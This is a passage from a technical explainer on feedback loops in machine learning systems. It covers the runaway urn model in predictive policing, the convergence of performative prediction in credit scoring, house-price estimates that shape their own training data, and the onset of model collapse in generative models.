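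Crime records come mainly from officers, who discover crimes such as drug possession, and from victims and witnesses, who report crimes such as burglary. Where patrols go directly affects what officers discover but has much less effect on what people report. Most of the disagreement about feedback in predictive policing is over how much of each kind of record the software uses.

### The urn model

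Ensign, Friedler and colleagues (2017), in *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing*, model the loop with one officer and two districts. An urn holds one ball for each recorded crime, coloured by district. Each day the officer draws a ball at random, puts it back and patrols the matching district. If the officer discovers a crime there, they add another ball of that colour to the urn. A district's chance of being patrolled therefore equals its share of recorded crime, which is meant to match its share of actual crime.

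Let *p* be A's share of the *N* balls, and let λ_A and λ_B be the probabilities that a visit to A or B leads to a discovery. Two events can change *p*:

- The officer visits A and discovers a crime, with probability p · λ_A. This raises *p* by (1 − p)/(N + 1).
- The officer visits B and discovers a crime, with probability (1 − p) · λ_B. This lowers *p* by p/(N + 1).

Multiplying each change by its probability and adding the two gives the expected change in one day:

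p(1 − p) · (λ_A − λ_B) / (N + 1)

If A has the higher discovery rate, this is positive for every *p* between 0 and 1. The only fixed points are 0 and 1, and only 1 is stable. Ensign and colleagues prove that the higher-rate district's share tends to 1 with certainty, even if the rates are as close as 11% and 10%.

When the rates are equal, the expected change is zero at every *p*, so nothing corrects early random deviations. The share settles at a random value whose distribution depends on the starting balls. If the urn starts with one ball of each colour, all final shares are equally likely.

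Now suppose the discovery rates are 0.12 in A and 0.10 in B, so that A should get 0.12/0.22 of the patrols, or about 55%. With equal patrols, A supplies 55% of the new records. But if the department then sends 55% of its patrols to A, A supplies 59% of the next records, and if it raises A's share of patrols to 59%, A supplies 63%. A's share keeps rising because the department counts the difference in crime again each time it adjusts the patrols.

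The theorem does not cover speed, and the basic urn changes extremely slowly because each new ball matters less as the total grows. Starting from ten balls of each colour, A's share would take about 50 million visits to reach 90% if each visit produced the expected change. Real systems give old records less weight or drop them, so new records continue to affect the loop. The table assumes that 1% of the records expire each day and that the department makes enough patrols for random variation to average out. The last column applies the correction described below.

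| Time | A's share, uncorrected | A's share, corrected |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 50% | 50% |
| 1 year | 66% | 54% |
| 2 years | 78% | 55% |
| 5 years | 96% | 55% |
| 10 years | 99.8% | 55% |

An evaluation after a few weeks would reveal little wrong with the uncorrected system. Biswas, She and Kang (2023) warn in *Towards Safe ML-Based Systems in Presence of Feedback Loops* that ordinary software tests can miss such gradual effects.

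### Discarding some of the discoveries

If 90% of patrols go to district A, A will produce nine times as many discoveries as district B even when crime is equal. Ensign and colleagues correct for this by keeping each discovery with a probability equal to the other district's share of patrols. Here the department would keep 10% of A's discoveries and 90% of B's. In the urn model, the officer draws a second ball after a discovery and adds a new ball only if the two colours differ.

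A new record from A now has probability p · λ_A · (1 − p), and one from B has probability (1 − p) · λ_B · p. Both contain the factor p(1 − p), so new records arrive in the ratio of λ_A to λ_B, however the department divides its patrols. The expected change in *p* is then proportional to

p(1 − p) · [λ_A − (λ_A + λ_B) · p]

This is positive when *p* is below λ_A/(λ_A + λ_B) and negative when *p* is above it. With rates of 0.12 and 0.10, A's share settles at 0.12/0.22, about 55%. If the department introduces the correction when A already has 90% of the patrols, A's share falls below 60% within a year under the table's assumptions. The values 0 and 1 are still fixed points, because a department that never visits a district cannot discover anything there, but they are now unstable.

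At the 55% fixed point, the correction discards about half of all discoveries. A department could instead keep them all and weight each in inverse proportion to the patrol rate, as statisticians do in surveys where some people are more likely to be selected than others. With either method, the department has to know where officers actually went, which may differ from where the software sent them.

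The correction also assumes that the discovery rate reflects the crime rate. Suppose crime is equal in the two districts but officers search people more often in A, so the discovery rates are again 0.12 and 0.10. The uncorrected loop would eventually send every patrol to A. The corrected loop would come much closer to the right share of 50%, but it would still settle at 55% of patrols in A.

### Simulations with data from Oakland

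The data for the paper's experiments came from an earlier simulation by Kristian Lum and William Isaac. As The Markup's *Does Predictive Police Technology Contribute to Bias* (2020) recounts, they used a national survey to estimate drug use in Oakland, California, and found it was probably spread fairly evenly across the city. They then ran PredPol's published algorithm on police records of drug crimes, and found that it would have sent police to Black neighbourhoods at about twice the rate of White ones.

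Ensign and colleagues modelled the two Oakland regions with the most recorded drug crimes and a third region chosen at random. The police had recorded 609, 379 and 7 incidents in these regions, while estimated drug use was 3.69, 2.82 and 2.36 incidents a day. The first region had 87 times as many records as the random one, but only about 1.6 times as much estimated drug use. The researchers used the past records to set how many balls each region started with, and the estimates to set the discovery rates. Each ball had a 1% chance of disappearing each day, and they ran each urn 1,000 times for 1,000 days.

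| Records used | Busiest region's share against the second | Busiest region's share against the random one |
|---|---|---|
| Target: in proportion to estimated drug use | 56.7% | 61.0% |
| Discoveries only | 100% | 100% |
| Discoveries and reports, equally weighted | about 60% | about 66% |
| Either kind of data, with the correction | near the target | near the target |

The 60% and 66% figures come from solving the model's equation for these rates. The simulated urns also settled at a wrong share when they used both kinds of record.

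A second experiment replaced the urn with PredPol's algorithm. Each day the algorithm trained on the previous 180 days of incidents and predicted a rate for each of two regions, and a random draw weighted by those rates decided where the police went. Over 300 one-year runs, the predictions varied wildly and did not converge to the right shares. When the researchers filtered the discoveries before training, the predictions still fluctuated, but around the right shares. The filter works without access to the algorithm's internals, so a department could apply it to a commercial product.

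### What residents' reports change

Reports arrive from both districts every day, wherever the officer is. They have the same role as the independent clicks *b* in the recommender loop of the first section. Residents keep adding records even in a district that receives no patrols, so 0 and 1 are no longer fixed points.

Let *w* be the weight of a report relative to a discovery, and assume that residents report crimes in proportion to the true rates. At a fixed point, A's share of patrols must equal its share of new records:

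p = (p · λ_A + w · λ_A) / (p · λ_A + (1 − p) · λ_B + w · (λ_A + λ_B))

For rates of 0.12 and 0.10, the stable solutions are:

| Weight of a report relative to a discovery | A's share of patrols |
|---|---|
| 0 (discoveries only) | 100% |
| 0.01 | 95% |
| 0.1 | 73% |
| 1 | 57% |
| Reports only | 54.5% |

Even a small weight on reports prevents a complete runaway, but a bias remains as long as discoveries count at all. Filtering the discoveries removes this bias in the model, because the expected additions are then proportional to the districts' crime rates. Ensign and colleagues use a slightly different version that also gives more weight to reports from the district the officer did not visit. In their PredPol simulation, the algorithm seemed prone to runaway feedback even with many reported incidents, and the correction again brought it close to the right shares.

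How much this matters depends on the mix of records. *Improving the Fairness of Deep-Learning, Short-term Crime Prediction with Under-reporting-aware Models* (2024) cites figures showing that victims or witnesses report about 80% of the crimes that police learn of, and police at the scene report about 6%. If discoveries made up 6% of the records and reports the rest, the urn in the example would settle at 54.8%, almost exactly the right value. For drug possession, where nearly every record is a discovery, the urn would show runaway feedback.

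Crime reports by victims are also biased. Akpinar, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova (2021), in *The effect of differential victim crime reporting on predictive policing systems*, simulated crime in Bogotá using a survey of about 10,000 residents. The share of victims who went to the police ranged from 13% to 33% across the city's 19 districts. A model similar to PredPol's, trained only on simulated reports, chose 50 hot spots a day. It predicted 20.4% of the true number of hot spots in Usaquén, where victims were least likely to report, and 126.1% in Kennedy, where 28% reported. The simulation contained no patrol feedback, so these errors came from uneven reporting and not from a runaway loop. Dividing the predictions by each district's reporting rate brought the number of hot spots closer to the truth, but the corrected model often still picked the wrong places within a district.

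Patrols may also affect whether people report crimes. *Permanent and transitory crime risk in variable-density hot spot analysis* (2025) reviews evidence that people are more willing to report crimes if they see the police as just and legitimate. Aggressive patrols could therefore reduce reports from the places they target, causing the software to underestimate crime there. *Urban Representation Learning for Identifying Potential Disparities in Crime Reporting* (2026) looks for districts whose records differ from those of similar districts, but warns that the difference does not estimate how much crime is missing from the records.

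### Later simulations

The urn model sends patrols in proportion to past records. Many real systems instead choose a fixed number of top-ranked places, which exaggerates small differences. *Bias in algorithms* (2022), by the European Union Agency for Fundamental Rights (FRA), compared allocation methods in a simulation of two districts with equal crime and no reports. A proportional rule that started with 20% of patrols in one district and 80% in the other kept that split, as the urn model predicts. A naive Bayes classifier, a simple machine learning model, moved all patrols to the second district within about 40 weeks. Even when patrols started evenly split, the classifier sent them all to one district in each of ten runs, five times to the first district and five times to the second. This took 75 weeks in some runs and more than 400 in one.

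The urn equation suggests why. When two districts have equal crime, a proportional rule does not tend to shift patrols toward either one. A method that gives the leading district a larger share of patrols than its share of the records enlarges any random lead. FRA found that cleaning the historical data was not very effective by itself, but limiting extreme predictions had some success. In other runs, the loop sent all patrols to a district that had less crime overall but more visible crime.

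The urn also assumes that discoveries rise in proportion to patrols, but a second officer on the same street usually finds fewer crimes than the first. In *A Comparative Simulation Study of the Fairness and Accuracy of Predictive Policing*, Semsar, Waters and colleagues (2026) give each officer in a neighbourhood a 50% chance of detecting a crime, so two officers detect 75% of crimes and three detect 87.5%. This saturation can stop a runaway. If districts A and B have 12 and 10 crimes a day and two officers divide their time between them, A's share of patrol time settles at about 65% under this formula. With ten officers, the share is about 55%, because they detect nearly every crime in both districts.

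Semsar and colleagues simulated 300 days of policing in Baltimore, treating real crime records as the true crimes. They varied the number of officers (40 or 400), the share of crimes that residents reported (none or 40%) and the crimes included (all types or only aggravated assault). In each of the eight combinations, they compared PredPol with two kinds of hot-spot map, one using a month of records and the other a longer history. Hot-spot maps add up past crimes by location without modelling aftershocks.

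PredPol detected the largest share of crimes on average in seven of the eight settings, and in five it had the smallest gap in police share between Black and White neighbourhoods. But with PredPol, patrols became more unequal between individual neighbourhoods over time in all eight settings, compared with six for the one-month maps and three for the long-history maps. PredPol's patrols shifted towards White neighbourhoods in most settings when it used all crimes, and towards Black neighbourhoods when it used only assaults. The racial gap sometimes narrowed and could then widen again, unlike the steady drift in the urn.

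Without simulating the particular city, it is hard to predict from these results which group a loop will harm. The results also depend on the records that Semsar and colleagues treat as the truth. If Baltimore's police had already missed crimes in some neighbourhoods, the simulation would miss them too. It also leaves out any effect of patrols on crime.

### Evidence from real police forces

Defenders of predictive policing say that the Oakland simulation tested a system nobody used. The Appeal's *The Truth About Predictive Policing and Race* (2018) points out that Oakland did not use PredPol, and PredPol neither predicts drug crimes nor uses arrests, because the company knows that the results would be discriminatory. In an account published by Santa Cruz Tech Beat, the company describes its data as victimisation records containing only the type, place and time of an incident and an identifying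 number. The Human Rights Data Analysis Group, which published the Oakland study, replies in its *FAQs on Predictive Policing and Bias* that the loop does not depend on the group's estimates of drug use. Even representative data become unrepresentative if police find additional crime wherever the software sends them.

That reply is correct if patrols add records, but whether they do is an empirical question. Akpinar and colleagues mention a trial in Pittsburgh in which about 20,000 hot-spot patrols led to only four arrests. If patrols there produced few other records, the loop gain through discoveries must have been tiny.

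The best-known trial took place in three divisions of the Los Angeles police between November 2011 and January 2013. Each day officers received a map of 20 boxes made by either an algorithm or a human analyst, with the choice between them made at random. The targets were burglary, car theft and theft from cars. *Does Predictive Policing Lead to Biased Arrests?* (Brantingham, Valasik and Mohler, 2018) found no significant difference in the ethnic make-up of arrests between algorithm days and analyst days. The algorithm's boxes had about twice as many arrests as the analysts' boxes, but they also had more crime. Arrests per crime were similar in two divisions and lower with the algorithm in the third.

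The trial is good evidence that the algorithm did not make arrests more biased day to day than the analysts' maps did, but it is weak evidence about feedback. The maps alternated within the same divisions, so records from an algorithm day could also influence later analyst days, and a slow drift would affect both groups. The trial also cannot show whether arrests were biased under both methods, as Brantingham and colleagues acknowledge.

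*Algorithmic Policing* (Jabri, 2023) comes closer to measuring the response to a patrol. In November 2019, a US jurisdiction with more than a million people added two kinds of burglary to the crimes that PredPol used, which changed the boxes that officers received. PredPol kept calculating the old boxes without sending them out, so Jabri could compare similar places with and without instructions to patrol. The instructions reduced serious property and violent crime by about 3 crimes per 1,000 boxes, and suggestive evidence indicated that they increased recorded traffic incidents. They also widened the gap between Black and White people in arrests for serious violent crimes and traffic incidents.

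If the software uses data on serious crimes, patrols that deter those crimes lower the next prediction for the same place, which makes the loop correcting. If it uses traffic offences, patrols generate extra records that raise the prediction, which makes the loop reinforcing. A correcting loop can still cause errors, because the software may treat a drop in crime caused by patrols as low underlying risk and move the patrols away.

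The Markup (2021) examined 5.9 million PredPol predictions for 38 US cities and counties. The areas with the most predictions had higher proportions of Black and Latino residents than their jurisdictions as a whole. A runaway loop could produce this pattern, but so could biased historical records or real differences in reported crime. In the 11 departments that supplied arrest data, arrest rates in a predicted area were the same on days with and without a prediction. Officers may have ignored the predictions, or their patrols may rarely have led to arrests. Nearly every department refused to release data on how officers responded to predictions. Without such records, outsiders cannot estimate the loop gain, and a department that does not keep them cannot apply the correction.

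## Credit scoring and house prices: retraining when people respond to predictions

A lender's model can change the borrowers it scores. A high predicted risk can raise an applicant's interest rate and so make default more likely, as in the first section's example. Applicants may also change their features to improve their scores, for example by closing a credit line. The lender then retrains the model on data from people who responded to the previous version, and applicants respond again to the new one.

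Economists argued about this problem long before machine learning. The survey *Performative Prediction* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) recounts that Oskar Morgenstern rejected economic forecasting in 1928 because a published forecast changes the economy it describes. In 1954, Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, and separately Herbert Simon, replied that a public forecast can still come true if the outcome varies continuously with the forecast. If both are numbers between 0 and 1, the graph of outcome against forecast is a continuous curve from the left edge of a square to the right edge. The curve must meet the diagonal, where the forecast equals the outcome. This proves that a fixed point exists, but not that a forecaster who keeps correcting the forecast will reach it.

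### Stable models and optimal models

*Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2021), the field's founding paper, extended the question to machine learning. It calls a prediction performative if the prediction influences the outcome. Its main device is the distribution map D, which takes a model's parameters θ to D(θ), the distribution of data that results from deploying that model, including everyone's response to it. The map never changes, so deploying the same model twice produces the same distribution. This leaves out populations that respond slowly or remember earlier models.

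Retraining then becomes a procedure called repeated risk minimisation:

θ(t+1) = the θ with the lowest average loss on data from D(θ(t))

A model is performatively stable, or a fixed point of retraining, if this procedure returns the same model. A model is performatively optimal if no other model would have a lower loss when each is measured on the data it would produce. An example adapted from Perdomo and colleagues shows that stable and optimal models can differ. Suppose a bank has two equally large groups of applicants. Without a model, 70% of group A and 30% of group B would default. The model predicts a risk of 50% + θ for group A and 50% − θ for group B, and each prediction moves the actual risk by a fifth of the prediction's distance from 50%.

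| Model | θ | Predicted risk, group A | Actual risk, group A | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained before any deployment | 0.20 | 70% | 74% | 0.194 |
| Stable | 0.25 | 75% | 75% | 0.188 |
| Optimal | 0.33 | 83% | 77% | 0.183 |

The stable model accurately predicts the defaults it helps to cause. The optimal model overestimates the risk in group A and underestimates it in group B, yet has a lower error, because it pushes outcomes towards the extremes, where they are easier to predict. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner call this steering, as opposed to learning. "Optimal" refers only to the bank's loss function, and more people in group A default under the optimal model than under either of the others.

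A bank can check stability by retraining on data collected under its current model and seeing whether the new model does any better on them. Optimality is harder to check because the bank can't be certain from these data how people would respond to a model it has never deployed. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare stable models to echo chambers because nothing in the data contradicts the model, even though a better one may exist.

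### The convergence theorem

The main theorem of Perdomo and colleagues gives a condition under which retraining reaches a stable model. It uses three constants:

- γ measures how sharply the loss curves upwards. A loss is γ-strongly convex if, for every data point, it curves at least as much as a parabola with second derivative γ.
- β limits how fast the gradient of the loss can change. A loss is β-jointly smooth if changing either the parameters or the data point changes the gradient by at most β times the size of that change.
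- ε measures how strongly people respond. A distribution map is ε-sensitive if switching between any two models shifts the data by at most ε times the distance between their parameters. The size of the shift is the earth mover's distance, which is the smallest average distance that the data points have to move to turn one distribution into the other.

If ε is below γ/β, there is exactly one stable model and retraining converges to it from any starting point.

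The proof compares the distance between two models before and after retraining. If the models start a distance *d* apart, their data differ by at most εd, so the gradients of the average loss differ by at most βεd. Each retrained model lies where its gradient is zero. Because of the curvature γ, changing the gradient by βεd moves this point by at most βεd/γ. The retrained models are therefore at most εβ/γ times as far apart as the originals. This ratio is an upper limit on the loop gain, and retraining is a contraction if it is below 1.

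After *t* rounds, the distance to the stable model is at most (εβ/γ)^t times the initial distance. If εβ/γ is 0.5, seven rounds reduce the distance to less than 1% of its initial value, but if it is 0.9, that could take 44 rounds.

The theorem also assumes that the bank minimises its loss exactly over the whole population each time it retrains. Perdomo and colleagues prove similar results for retraining by single gradient steps and for finite samples, under stricter conditions on ε. With finite samples, retraining reaches only a small neighbourhood of the stable model, and the number of samples in their bound grows exponentially with the number of features.

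Another of their theorems shows that the distance between a stable model and an optimal one is at most 2Lε/γ, where L is the fastest rate at which the loss can change as a data point moves. If people respond weakly, ε is small, so a stable model is close to optimal.

### A worked case with one parameter

Suppose that the model predicts a single number θ for everyone, and that the population mean after deployment is 10 + εθ. Under squared loss the best prediction is the mean, so

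θ(t+1) = 10 + ε · θ(t)

This is the recommender loop from the first section with ε as the loop gain. For squared loss, β and γ are equal, so the theorem requires ε to be below 1. Starting from 0, the predictions settle at 20 if ε is 0.5 and grow without limit if ε is 1.1. A stable model exists at −100 when ε is 1.1, but retraining moves the predictions away from it. If ε is exactly 1, there is no stable model and the predictions rise by 10 every round.

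The constant ε measures the size of the response but not its direction. If the mean is 10 − 1.1θ, so that people move against the prediction, the sequence is 10, −1, 11.1, −2.2 and 12.4. This loop also diverges, but it oscillates with growing swings. A remedy that works for it can fail for the loop that diverges in one direction.

### What fails without each assumption

Perdomo and colleagues give a counterexample for each condition. The scalar case with ε of 1 or more shows why the response has to be weak enough.

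Without strong convexity, retraining can fail to converge no matter how weakly people respond to predictions. Suppose the loss is yθ, with θ between −1 and 1, and the outcome *y* equals εθ, where ε > 0 is the strength of the response. If the current θ is even slightly positive, so is *y*, and the loss is lowest at θ = −1. The next outcome is then negative, which makes θ = 1 the best choice. Retraining alternates between −1 and 1 forever, although θ = 0 is a stable model. Because the loss has no curvature, a slight change in the data can move the minimum from one end of the range to the other.

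Smoothness rules out a loss with corners, where the gradient jumps. The counterexample is a hinge loss, which is flat on one side of a corner and steep on the other, with a quadratic penalty added to make it strongly convex. With ε at 0.1, retraining alternates between 2 and −5. A smaller ε makes the swing larger because the model must move further to reach the corner.

The population can also respond abruptly. Suppose the outcome is 1 if the prediction is below 0.5 and 0 otherwise. A bank that predicts 0 observes 1, retrains to predict 1, observes 0, and so on. No prediction is stable, so better optimisation cannot help. Such jumps occur when an institution acts on a cutoff. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (Farina and Perdomo, 2026) cites research on public schools in Wisconsin, which found that students' likelihood of graduating jumps at the predicted probability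 below which schools intervene.

A bank can fix the first failure by adding a quadratic penalty to its loss, which supplies the missing curvature. A larger penalty raises γ, so retraining stays stable under a stronger response, but it also pulls the model away from the best fit. Leakage in an adaptive flight controller has the same drawback.

### The credit-scoring simulation

Perdomo and colleagues tested the theorem on records from a credit-scoring competition on the data science site Kaggle. They selected 18,357 people, of whom 45% had defaulted, and described each by ten features. Applicants in the simulation could change three of these: how much of their available credit they used, how many credit lines they had open, and how many real estate loans they held. The bank used logistic regression, a standard model for yes-or-no outcomes, with a quadratic penalty.

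Each applicant weighs the benefit of a lower predicted risk against the cost of changing a feature, which rises with the square of the change. The best response is to move from *x* to

x − ε · θ

in each changeable feature, where θ is the model's coefficient for that feature. If a feature raises the predicted risk, applicants reduce it, and a higher ε means that changes are cheaper. The changes do not affect whether anyone repays. They are also the same size for every applicant, so the bank's ranking stays as it was while everyone's predicted risk falls.

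Retraining converged within a few rounds for small values of ε and diverged for large ones. The penalty set γ at about 0.054 and β was at least 2, so the theorem guaranteed convergence only for ε below about 0.027. Of the values tried for full retraining, only 0.01 met this condition, but retraining also converged for some values above that limit. Gradient descent also converged for small values, although none of them met its stricter condition. The runs tested only a few values of ε, so they do not show exactly where convergence stops.

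The guarantee applies only when applicants game the model very little. The researchers scaled every feature to a standard deviation of 1, so for a coefficient of 0.1, an applicant at ε = 0.01 would change the feature by a thousandth of a standard deviation. At ε = 80, which the experiments also used, the change would be eight standard deviations. Any realistic response probably lies between these values, where the guarantee doesn't apply and the only way to learn what retraining does is to test it.

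Perdomo and colleagues plotted the path of the parameters in a smaller version with two features. For a small ε, retraining stopped close to the optimal model. For a large ε, the parameters oscillated, as in the scalar case where people move against the prediction. The experiments support the mathematics, but they are weak evidence about lending because the researchers chose how the simulated applicants respond. Real applicants differ in what they know and can afford, and the simulation leaves out the effect of interest rates on default.

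### Training on data from several rounds

A bank that retrains only on its newest data discards evidence of how people responded to earlier models. In *Tight Lower Bounds and Improved Convergence in Performative Prediction*, Khorsandi, Gupta and colleagues (2024) proved that the convergence rate in the original theorem is the best possible for retraining on the latest round alone. They also showed that training on an equal mixture of data from the last two rounds converges for a wider range of responses. In their framework, which measures sensitivity by a different distance between distributions, the mixture raises the limit on the loop gain from 1 to about 1.155.

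The scalar case shows where the gain comes from. With a mean of 10 − 1.1θ, training on the last two rounds gives 10, 4.5, 2.0, 6.4 and 5.4, and the predictions settle at about 4.8. Averaging cancels part of each overshoot. With a mean of 10 + 1.1θ there is no overshoot to cancel, and the predictions still grow without limit, though more slowly. (This case has an unbounded loss, which their theorem excludes.)

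Older data cannot help much in the worst case. Under the assumptions of the original theorem, Khorsandi and colleagues construct a problem in which no weighting of past rounds can multiply the distance to the stable model by less than εβ/(2γ) per round, which is half the original ratio. Their proof gives the best result for averages over two rounds and worse results for longer averages.

Averaging over more rounds worked better in their credit simulation, which used the same Kaggle data but modelled the response differently. The higher an applicant's predicted risk, the more likely the simulation was to redraw the applicant's changeable features at random. The researchers measured how much each model's loss changed once the population had responded. Using two rounds instead of one cut this change by nearly half, especially early on, and the advantage persisted after 50 rounds. Windows of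 four rounds, half the history and the whole history reduced the change further, but by less each time, while memory and computing time grew in proportion to the window.

How often the bank deploys a new model also matters. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare deploying after every small update with making many updates on the same data before each deployment. Frequent deployment works well if people respond weakly. If they respond more strongly, delaying deployment converges faster and needs fewer deployments, but it takes more data.

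### When no stable model exists

No single prediction is stable for the population that responds abruptly at 0.5. Farina and Perdomo avoid this problem by letting the institution choose at random among the models it has trained. Their result applies to no-regret algorithms. Regret is the total loss of the models an algorithm deployed, minus the total loss of the best single model on the same data. An algorithm has no regret if this difference, divided by the number of rounds, shrinks to zero.

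They prove that an equal mixture of all the models from a low-regret algorithm becomes stable, however people respond. Stable here means that, on average, no single model would have done better on the data that the mixture produced. The proof is short because regret already compares models on data that the deployed models generated. The remaining difference comes from random sampling and averages out. For strongly convex losses, the gap from exact stability shrinks roughly in proportion to 1 over the number of rounds.

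Retraining on all past data is one such algorithm for strongly convex losses. In the example with the jump, suppose a bank first predicts 0 and then always predicts the average of all outcomes so far. Its next predictions are 1, 0.5, 0.33, 0.5, 0.4, 0.5 and 0.43. They approach 0.5, which is the best prediction for the resulting outcomes, half zeros and half ones. In this example, 0.5 is also the performatively optimal prediction.

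Using a mixture also avoids having to find a single stable model, which can be computationally hard. Farina and Perdomo cite recent work proving that, above the threshold, finding one is PPAD-hard even for smooth, strongly convex losses. This makes it at least as hard as computing equilibria in general games, for which no efficient method is known.

They conclude that common algorithms such as gradient descent prevent runaway feedback loops. That is true only in a limited sense, because the guarantees assume bounded losses. In the scalar case with ε = 1.1 and predictions capped at 100, retraining on the newest data reaches the cap in eight rounds and stays there, while the population mean is 120. The model counts as stable because no permitted prediction does better on those data. Retraining on all past data also moves toward the cap but takes about 620 rounds, so an observer could spend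 years mistaking the slow climb for convergence. Choosing randomly among models creates another problem in lending, since two identical applicants can receive different predictions.

### Can a bank measure ε?

The definition of ε covers every pair of models, including models that no bank would deploy. Dividing the shift in the data between two deployments by the distance between their models gives only a lower bound on ε. A bank can therefore show that ε is above the threshold, but not that it is below. With many features, the bank also needs a very large sample to estimate the earth mover's distance accurately.

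Other changes in the population make the estimate worse. In the scalar case with ε = 0.5, a prediction of 10 produces a mean of 15, and a prediction of 15 produces a mean of 17.5. Dividing the change in the mean, 2.5, by the change in the prediction, 5, gives the correct value of 0.5. If a recession raises the second mean by 3 over the same period, the estimate becomes 1.1, and a stable loop appears unstable. A bank could avoid this by using two models at the same time on randomly chosen groups, as long as applicants respond to the model for their own group.

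Both credit simulations derive ε from a response that the researchers wrote into the code, rather than measuring it in a population. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues, 2026) classifies methods by how much the institution must know about the distribution map. Some methods need only data samples, while others need a mathematical model of the response. The institution has to estimate that model, and errors in the estimate carry over into the trained model.

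A more modest aim is to detect whether predictions are changing the data at all. *Identifying Predictions That Influence the Future* proposes a method called CheckerBoard that tries to distinguish this kind of change from other drift in a data stream. It performed well on synthetic and partly synthetic data with self-fulfilling feedback of varying strength. However, it tests whether a loop is present and does not measure ε in a working system. The Wisconsin finding comes from real outcomes, but it covers only the effect of an intervention at one cutoff, not the response to a change in the whole model.

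The largest possible response may be the wrong quantity for a bank to use in judging whether its own loop will settle, since the simulation converged well beyond the guaranteed range. The bank can instead estimate the loop gain near its current model from successive retrainings, as in the first section, although drift affects that estimate too.

### House prices that follow the estimate

An online house-price estimate can affect its model's training data more directly than a credit score can. Buyers and sellers see the estimate, treat it as the market price and agree on a price close to it. The model then retrains on that sale.

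Khritankov (2021), in *Analysis of Hidden Feedback Loops in Continuous Machine Learning Systems*, simulated this with the Boston housing dataset. The model starts with 30% of the records. At each step, a user looks up one of the remaining houses. With probability *p*, called usage, the user adopts a price drawn at random around the model's estimate. Otherwise, the user keeps the original price. The draw's variance is *s* times the model's mean squared error. Khritankov calls *s* adherence, although a higher *s* means users follow the estimate less closely. The new record replaces the oldest one in the training data, and in the main examples the model retrains every 20 steps.

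Accuracy appeared to improve in the main examples. On held-out data, R², the share of price variation the model explains, rose towards 1 for both a linear model and a more flexible one built from decision trees. It rose faster when more users adopted the estimates. When *p* was 0.75, R² came close to 1 if *s* was below about 1.25 for the linear model and 0.5 for the decision trees. When *p* was below 0.5, R² could fall short of 1 or decline. As a rule of thumb, Khritankov suggests suspecting a loop if *p* may exceed 0.5 and *s* may be below 1.

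A simplified calculation explains much of this. Suppose that all the data are replaced between one retraining and the next, and that the model is right on average. If V₀ is the variance of the original prices around the model's estimates, the measured error variance V follows

V(t+1) = p · s · V(t) + (1 − p) · V₀

The loop gain is *ps*. If it is below 1, the error settles at (1 − p)/(1 − ps) times its original value, which is a fall if *s* is below 1 and a rise if *s* is above 1. If *ps* is above 1, the error grows without limit. With *p* = 0.7 and *s* = 0.3, the measured error variance falls by 62% although the model has learned nothing new about houses. The calculation is incomplete, because Khritankov's linear model still came close to a perfect score at values of *s* slightly above 1.

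Veprikov, Afanasyev and Khritankov (2024), in *A Mathematical Model of the Hidden Feedback Loop Effect in Machine Learning*, study the whole distribution of the model's errors. They prove that if a suitable curve bounds the distribution and keeps narrowing in the right proportions, the errors collapse to zero. If the curve keeps widening, the errors spread without limit. The theorem does not derive either outcome from *p* and *s*, so they tested combinations of *p* and *s* values on two synthetic datasets of 2,000 records each.

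| Usage *p* | Adherence *s* | Loop gain *ps* | Errors in the experiments |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | Collapsed towards zero |
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.09 | Stayed almost the same |
| 1 | 3 | 3 | Spread out |

All three agree with the simplified calculation, which predicts a fall of about 1% in the second case. The experiments used only linear models, and no one has shown that house buyers follow either rule for choosing prices.

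### Low measured error and wrong prices

A small measured error means that sale prices are close to the model's estimates, but those prices may still differ from what buyers would have paid without the model. Suppose buyers would pay an average of *v* for a certain kind of house, and a fraction *p* of sales take place exactly at the estimate θ. The average recorded price is then (1 − p)v + pθ, which has the same form as 10 + εθ, with *p* in place of ε. If *p* is below 1, retraining converges to *v*. If *p* is 1, so that every sale takes place at the estimate, retraining returns whatever price the model started with, so every price is stable and has zero measured error.

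A step test on this loop shows that error on held-out sales can understate the model's distance from the market value, even when some buyers ignore the estimate. Suppose the model and the market agree on $300,000, 90% of sales follow the estimate, and the market value suddenly rises to $360,000. In the next round, 90% of sales still take place at $300,000 and 10% at $360,000, so the retrained model predicts $306,000. Its average error on held-out sales from that round is $10,800, but its prediction is $54,000 below the market value.

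Each retraining removes only a tenth of the gap, so the correction gain is 1 − p, and the loop needs 29 rounds to come within 5% of the full adjustment. In every round, the measured error is only a fifth of the remaining gap. The loop meets the stability condition and responds smoothly, without overshoot, but in practice the market would probably move again before the model caught up.

*Does Machine Learning Amplify Pricing Errors in the Housing Market?* (2023) reaches a more pessimistic conclusion with an economic model in which sellers decide how far to trust the algorithm. Feedback makes the algorithm's estimate of its own error too low, so sellers rely on it too much. In equilibrium, sale prices can become entirely erratic relative to what buyers want. This result is theoretical and does not show that any real housing market has reached such a state.

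Khritankov suggests checking for the loop before deployment by asking whether the training data come from people who see the predictions. For a running system, Khritankov proposes tracking the accuracy of a simple baseline model, which should not improve over time. An unexplained improvement is a warning sign of a loop, but an easier mix of houses could also improve accuracy, and a loop with *s* above 1 would reduce it. Testing the model only on sales in which neither the buyer nor the seller saw an estimate would be a more direct check. In the example above, this test would have shown the full $54,000 error after the first retraining.

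## Generative models trained on their own output

A generative model learns the distribution of its training data, such as text or images, and produces new samples that resemble that data. These samples can enter the next training set directly, whereas in the house-price loop, people had to act on the model's output before it could affect the data.

Developers often train models on AI output by accident, because they collect training text from the web, which contains text generated by earlier models. ITPro's *What is model collapse and why is it a risk* cites a 2025 study by the company Ahrefs of 900,000 English-language web pages. About 2.5% were purely AI-generated, and another 71.7% mixed human and AI writing. Developers also use synthetic data on purpose. Wu, Zhou and Su (2026), in *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?*, give the examples of artificial health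 records, which protect patients' privacy, and distillation, in which a small model is trained to imitate a large one.

In the best-known warning about this loop, *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (*Nature*, 2024), Shumailov, Gal and colleagues found that training models indiscriminately on generated content causes irreversible defects, in which rare cases (the tails of the original distribution) disappear. They called this model collapse and showed it in language models and two simpler kinds of generative model. ITPro describes one test in which the researchers repeatedly trained the open language model OPT-125M on its own outputs, after which it answered a prompt about historical architecture with text about rabbits.

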